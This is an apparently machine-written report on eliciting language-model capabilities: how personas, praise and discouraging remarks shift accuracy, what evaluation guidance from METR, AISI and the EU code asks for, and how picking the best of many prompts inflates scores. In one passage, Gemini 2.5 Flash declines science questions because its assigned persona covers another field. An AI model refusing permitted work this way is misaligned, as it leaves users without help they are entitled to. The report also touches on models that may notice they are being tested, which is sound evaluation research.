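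Encouragement has a slightly better record. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, compared encouraging, provocative and critical remarks. GPT-3.5's average accuracy on nine hard tasks rose from 56.6% to 60.0% with encouragement, but it also rose to 58.4% with provocation and 58.5% with criticism. Much of this comes from one task, tracking who ends up with which object after a series of swaps, where all three kinds of remark raised accuracy by 13 to 21 points. Without that task, average accuracy rises by 2.2 points with encouragement and 0.1 with criticism, and falls by 0.6 with provocation. A shorter version of the same task was among the three on which the 2023 ChatGPT model didn't write out its steps unprompted, so the remarks may have worked by getting the model to write out its reasoning.

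Discouragement has a more reliable effect. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) told five older models that a task was probably too hard for them and that there was no point in trying. The answers became shorter, and a judge model rated them worse. Prompts that offered money or a sense of purpose had mixed effects. Expert and toddler personas show the same asymmetry.

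Two smaller results suggest modest effects at most. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (2026) found that encouraging remarks written by people raised accuracy by about 2%, while angry ones barely changed it. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) tested GPT-OSS-20B with a prompt that rewarded caution and one that rewarded confidence. The cautious prompt led to longer reasoning and more hedging. At a high reasoning setting, the model gave 19 correct answers out of 24 with the cautious prompt and 16 with the confident one. The two prompts tied at a medium setting.

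Hardly anyone has tested a plain success claim on an assistant. The nearest test is by Luo and colleagues, where the promise of a favorable comment made no difference to a small chat model. No study seems to have put "The solution below passed every test" in front of a coding assistant's answer and compared it with "failed every test." Nor does any study seem to have tested false praise, such as telling a model that it got the last ten questions right when it didn't. Ji and colleagues tested leading models from early 2026 on open-ended work, but there is no comparable test of how expert personas affect accuracy in the strongest models from the end of that year.

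### Why the added words matter

At least four explanations could account for these results, and more than one may be right. The first is that the model infers the author's skill from the persona and answers at that level. This would explain why low-skill personas reduce accuracy and why accuracy rises slightly with the persona's education. But an assistant has also learned to follow instructions, and "You are a four-year-old who thinks the moon is made of cheese" is close to an instruction to answer badly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusals also look like instruction-following. The persona studies can't tell whether the model is inferring the author's skill or following an instruction.

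Extra instructions could also interfere with the task. Interference can't explain the gains, but it would explain why names and colors hurt performance, why longer personas lowered MMLU scores more, why the fake email distracted some models, and why GPT-5.4 broke more formatting rules when given a role.

Longer reasoning can explain many of the gains. A persona or a remark may lead a model to write out steps it would otherwise skip, which helps on puzzles but does little for factual recall. This would also explain why personas matter less than they did in 2023, since many newer models reason at length without being told to. This explanation fits the early role-play results and the models trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning especially well, although few of the studies measured how long the reasoning was.

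Any change in wording shifts a model's answers a little, so a researcher who tries enough personas will find some that seem to help. In *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024) compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant." Results varied more across the personas than across the paraphrases in all seven models and on all five datasets. Chance effects of wording therefore don't seem to explain all of the variation, though the personas also differ more in wording than the paraphrases do.

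Interference and longer reasoning seem to explain more of the evidence on accuracy than the idea that the model infers an author from the persona. The case for an inferred author is strongest for low-skill personas, though a serious alternative explanation there is that the model is following the instruction to act unskilled. Instruction following is probably enough to explain the effects on style, because a request for a data scientist's answer is also a request for the things a data scientist would discuss.

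An experiment could separate the explanations by placing different passages of equal length before the same checkable problems. The passages would describe an expert in the right field, an expert in the wrong field, a beginner, and something irrelevant, such as an office. Researchers would write each passage in about 30 wordings and compare the results with those from a bare prompt that contains no praise. They would run every condition twice, once letting the model reason freely and once holding its reasoning to a fixed length.

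| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
| --- | --- |
| Inferred author | The right expert beats the irrelevant passage, even at a fixed reasoning length |
| Interference | All passages lower accuracy by similar amounts, and longer versions lower it more |
| Longer reasoning | All passages help when reasoning is free, and none help when its length is fixed |
| Chance wording | Wordings of one persona differ from each other as much as different personas do |

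A model prompted to answer as a beginner could answer badly just to follow instructions, so researchers need to test for this separately. They could replace the description of the beginner with a careless solution to an unrelated problem, which shows low skill without asking for it. If accuracy still drops, the model isn't simply following instructions, though it may be copying the errors. Running the same prompts on the base model would show how much of the effect post-training has removed.

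## What this means for measuring a model's abilities

A model that answers 40% of a test's questions correctly might answer more with a better prompt, a longer time limit or a calculator. Its score is therefore a lower bound on its ability, and elicitation is an attempt to raise that bound toward the true value. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), points out that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let a model solve more tasks.

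Sometimes a score overstates a model's ability, so it can't be treated as a lower bound. On four-option questions, a model that can answer 20% of them and picks at random on the rest will score 40% on average. The questions may also have been in the training data, or the model may have found the answers online during the test.

Adding a persona often leaves a model's score unchanged even when the model could do better. So if an evaluator adds an expert persona and the score stays at 40%, that is weak evidence that 40% is the model's limit.

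If a persona doesn't raise a model's score, that can be only weak evidence that the model lacks hidden ability. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has substantial hidden ability. If it does, a persona would reveal it 10% of the time. If it doesn't, the persona never raises the score. After seeing no change, the evaluator should still give hidden ability a probability of 0.45/0.95, or 47%. With a technique that reveals hidden ability 70% of the time, the same result would have lowered the probability to 23%.

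### What an unchanged score can mean

The model may already have been doing its best, perhaps because of its post-training. Even then, the score only measures the model's best performance in that setup. The same model might find its own mistakes if it could run the code.

The model may instead have ignored the claim. One check is whether anything else about the answers changed, such as their length or style. Another is to give the model a low-skill persona. If that lowers the score, the model responds to at least some descriptions of skill, though it could still ignore praise.

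A third possibility is that the model used the claim but couldn't recognize success. If it accepts nearly all of its own median functions when asked to judge them, a claim of success can't help it choose the correct ones. A program that tests the functions can identify them, so the model is able to write correct functions even though the claim did not elicit that ability.

Finally, the model may lack the ability. This is the hardest explanation to establish because it requires many failures under good conditions. If a model fails a problem in 100 independent attempts, its success rate on that problem is probably below 3%, since a model with a 3% success rate would fail all 100 attempts only about 5% of the time. This estimate applies only to the prompt and tools the evaluator used.

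The test may also have been too small to detect a gain. If an evaluator tests two prompts on separate sets of 200 questions and both score around 40%, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points, so the evaluator could easily miss a real 5-point improvement.

A null result is more informative when the technique had a good chance of working and the evaluator looked for other reasons it might have failed. For example, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, compared its own scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026). A scaffold is the software that lets a model take actions and see their results. It was reasonable to expect the two commercial scaffolds to do better, because the companies had optimized them for their own models.

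METR compared Claude Code and Codex with its own scaffolds and found no statistically significant difference in how well the models performed. It estimated the length of task each model could complete, measured by how long the task takes a person, then recalculated the results on many random resamples of the data. Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with METR's simplest scaffold in 50.7% of resamples, and GPT-5 did better with Codex than with METR's more complex scaffold in 14.5%.

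METR then read transcripts of tasks on which the commercial scaffolds had done much worse. It found that the scoring code had rejected some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks, so METR rescored them. In case Claude Code needed more tokens, METR also raised the limit from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the estimate. METR still thinks that extra prompting against giving up early could help moderately.

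### What the guidance asks for

An evaluator can't try every elicitation method, so the main practical question is how much elicitation is enough. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, recommends matching what realistic adversaries could achieve with their resources. It also recommends leaving a margin for better techniques, or treating results as valid only for a limited time, because users often find new ways to get more out of a model in the months after its release.

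The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a similar standard. Companies that sign it agree to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to match the elicitation skills of the relevant misusers, and to match the tools and software the model is likely to have in normal use. Under the code, evaluation teams need enough time, with at least 20 business days appropriate for most cases, and engineers who can find bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can comply with the law in other ways, and enforcement was due to start in August 2026.

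The Frontier Model Forum also advises evaluators to separate easily fixed problems, such as poor prompting, from real limits on ability. METR's (2024) guidelines, which it describes as informed guesses, give a more detailed rule. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on almost any task. For example, a model might submit an answer without checking it despite having plenty of tokens left, or wrongly say that it can't use the internet. METR advises evaluators to fix these even if they first appear in the final test. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, but count any that remain in the final test. METR also describes tradeoffs, where a fix for one task would hurt performance on others. A model that checks every step may run out of tokens, but telling it to check less would cause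 errors on other tasks.

By this standard, a success claim or persona can at most fix spurious failures. It might get a model to stop giving up early, but it can't correct a misunderstanding. A persona can also cause a spurious failure, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash declined science questions because its assigned expertise was in another field.

UK AISI lists prompts among its elicitation techniques, but its examples encourage strategic thinking or breaking a task into parts rather than praise the model. Its protocol also calls for a suitable baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report negative results so that colleagues don't repeat the work.

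METR suggests a better way than adding a persona to check whether a score is close to the model's limit. Evaluators would state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team would then try to prove them wrong.

Developers' reports make it hard to judge how well they follow such advice. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) examined the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and found that detailed lists of elicitation conditions were among the less developed items in all three. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares later reports with the EU code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results based on five attempts in some tests related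 to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Small details in these reports can matter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 originally reported that Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at maximum reasoning effort. A correction two days later changed this to high effort. An evaluator who assumed the highest setting was best would have underestimated the model on that test.

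### What other methods add

Most other elicitation methods give a model more to work with than a success claim does.

Worked examples show the model the expected format and a way to solve the problem. They can also suggest that the author is competent, but a mistake in an example may lead to mistakes in the answer, as it did in the Codex experiments. Few recent measurements isolate the effect of worked examples on leading models. If the examples teach the model a new method, its score no longer measures only what it could do without them.

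Much better evidence supports giving a model more reasoning time. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on software engineering tasks and about 22% on mathematics and academic questions, some of which had an upper limit of 5 million. About 8% of AISI's short cybersecurity tasks were solvable only with a limit of at least 10 million tokens.

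The token limit affects estimates of task length even more. At an 80% success rate, the best models could complete cybersecurity tasks that take a person about 2 hours when given 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when given 50 million. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a low limit cuts off the hardest ones first and makes a model seem unable to do them.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, also from AISI, found no plateau within the budgets it tested. Each tenfold increase in computation improved performance by about the same amount. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model AISI tested stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

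Tools such as a Python interpreter make these checks possible. But METR's comparison of scaffolds suggests that more elaborate software may add little once a model has basic tools.

Repeated sampling with a checker can find correct answers that a model rarely writes. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and 20 attempts, this chance is 64%.

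*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on six models and five benchmarks. A model could keep submitting answers during one long attempt. In one condition, the model learned whether each answer was correct. In the other, it learned only that the system had saved its answer, so it had to judge for itself whether to continue.

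Repeated submission improved performance on all five benchmarks. Feedback about correctness mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks. Splitting the same token budget into separate attempts worked best on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench, where the model answers questions without working in a software environment.

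A checker can also make a score misleading. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that knows nothing and makes ten independent guesses would be right at least once 94% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. Even with open questions, the score measures the model and checker together, so it fairly estimates what a user could achieve only if the user also has a way to recognize a correct answer.

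**Fine-tuning** trains the model further, often on a small number of examples. In the 2025 experiment with comments on mathematics answers, training only on correct answers raised a small model's score by about five points. The Frontier Model Forum describes versions of models with fewer safety restrictions, which developers keep for testing so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. But enough training creates new ability instead of revealing existing ability. METR's rule helps here too, since a failure counts as spurious only if a relatively small amount of training or a simple software change fixes it.

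| Method | What it adds | Recent evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert persona | A description of the author | No reliable gain for six models on GPQA Diamond |
| Worked examples | A format, a method and a sign of the author's skill | Few separate measurements on leading models |
| More reasoning time | Computation | About 25% on software tasks from ten times the tokens |
| Better scaffold | More elaborate use of tools | No significant gain for two models over METR's scaffolds |
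| Repeated submission | More chances, with or without a checker | Gains on all five benchmarks |
| Fine-tuning | New training | 5.4 points for a small model on mathematics |

These results suggest that an evaluator with limited time should raise the token limit and provide a way to check answers before trying more flattering prompts. This ranking is imprecise because the results come from different models and tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, also concludes that evaluators need large token budgets to understand recent models' cybersecurity abilities.

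When a model doesn't improve with more computation, the cause is ambiguous, as it is when a model doesn't improve with a persona. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the task may not benefit from extra computation, or the model may have run into a turn limit, a timeout or poor handling of long conversations.

### Testing the wording of a prompt

Prompt wording is still cheap to test, and a well-designed comparison can show more than whether one persona raises the score. It needs at least six prompts. The neutral baseline must contain no praise anywhere, including in the system prompt. The other five add passages of about the same length. For the median task, they might look like this:

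| Prompt | Addition to the request |
| --- | --- |
| Neutral baseline | None |
| Matched-length control | "The office where this team works has large windows." |
| Modest claim | "The solution below has passed the project's usual tests." |
| Extravagant claim | "The solution below is the finest code ever written." |
| Low-skill persona | "You are in your first week of learning programming." |
| Method | "List unusual inputs first, then check the code against each." |

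The method shouldn't contain the answer, because an instruction such as "Remember to average the two middle values" would raise the score even if the model couldn't work out that step on its own.

Every prompt gets the same questions, token limit, tools and scoring. Repeated trials are necessary because a model's answers to the same question vary. Suppose there are 200 questions and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. With one trial per question, the difference between two prompts has a standard error of 5 points. With ten trials, it falls to 1.6 points. Running ten trials for all six prompts requires 12,000 answers, which is practical for short questions but expensive for tasks that take millions of tokens.

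Running more trials doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions, since a prompt may help on some and hurt on others. If its effect has a standard deviation of 10 points across questions, this adds 0.7 points of uncertainty on a 200-question test. The evaluator can also write ten versions of each passage and use a different one in each trial, so that the result doesn't depend on one wording.

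The evaluator should record refusals, formatting errors and the length of the model's reasoning, since longer reasoning alone can raise a score. Asking the model to judge its finished answers under the neutral prompt is also useful because it shows how well the model recognizes success.

| Result compared with the baseline | Likely explanation | What it says about the baseline score |
| --- | --- | --- |
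| No prompt changes the score | The model ignores such text, or the questions are much too easy or too hard | Almost nothing about hidden ability |
| Only the low-skill persona changes it, for the worse | The model responds to low skill but already aims for good work | Praise is unlikely to raise it, but other methods might |
| The modest claim helps and the extravagant one doesn't | The model responds to believable claims | It is too low |
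| Both claims help, but the control doesn't | The model treats praise as a request for better work | It is too low |
| The method helps, but the claims don't | The model could use the method but didn't do so unprompted | It is too low |
| Every addition helps, including the control | Extra text helps, perhaps through longer reasoning | It is too low, but praise isn't the reason |
| Every addition hurts | Extra text interferes with the task | It is the best of these six scores |

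These explanations are the most likely, but others are possible. For example, a low-skill persona may act as an instruction to answer badly, and Maia-2's play at low ratings showed that a weak move doesn't always mean the model lacks knowledge.

### Why the best prompt needs a second test

Evaluators often try many more than six prompts and report the highest score, which creates an error even if every prompt is equally good. Suppose 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 40%, and the evaluator scores each on its own set of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is

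√(0.4 × 0.6 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 points.

The highest of 20 independent scores is on average about 1.87 standard errors above the true value. The top-scoring prompt will therefore score about 46%, although it is no better than the others. As with the lucky gamblers, selecting for a good outcome also selects for luck. Trying fewer prompts reduces the error, but even the top scorer of five would score about 44%.

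In practice, some prompts are usually better than others, but much of the top-scoring prompt's lead may still be luck. Suppose the prompts' true accuracies follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, and each score again has a standard error of 3.5 points. Then only about a quarter of a prompt's lead over the average reflects higher true accuracy, so a top-scoring prompt that leads by 8 points is probably only about 2 points better than average.

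When every prompt is tested on the same 200 questions, an unusually easy set raises all 20 scores together, so it doesn't make one prompt look better than another. How much this helps depends on how consistently the model answers each question.

Suppose that, whatever the prompt, the model always answers 32 of the 200 questions correctly, always misses 72, and has a 50% chance on the other 96. Its true accuracy on this set is (32 + 48)/200, or 40%. Only the 96 uncertain questions can make the prompts' scores differ, so the standard error falls to 2.4 points and the best of 20 prompts would score about 45%. If the model always gave the same answer to each question, every prompt would score exactly 40%. If it instead had a 40% chance on every question, testing every prompt on the same questions would make no difference, and the best prompt would again score about 46%.

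Repeating each question ten times shrinks this error further. In the example with 96 uncertain questions, the best prompt would score only about 41%. But repetition can't show whether the prompt works on other questions. A prompt that mentions prime numbers may do well because this set has many questions about them, and it would keep its lead however often the evaluator repeated the test.

The evaluator therefore has to retest the winning prompt and the neutral baseline on new questions. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises testers to do this. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the UK, the US and the EU. The paper describes failure to separate the questions used to choose a prompt from those used to test it as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation.

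As a starting point, it suggests using two to five questions for exploration, 70–80% for choosing prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. The evaluator shouldn't look at the final-score questions while choosing a prompt, and should record every setting tried. Without that record, a reader can't tell whether a score of 46% came from one prompt or from the best of 20.

The evaluator should report the winning prompt's score on the new questions. If all 20 prompts have a true accuracy of 40%, the winner's score will fall on average from about 46% to 40%. If a prompt scores much higher on the practice tasks than on the final ones, METR treats the gap as a sign that the evaluator has fitted the prompt to the practice tasks. The evaluator should retest only the winner, because testing all 20 prompts on the new questions and reporting the best score would repeat the original error.
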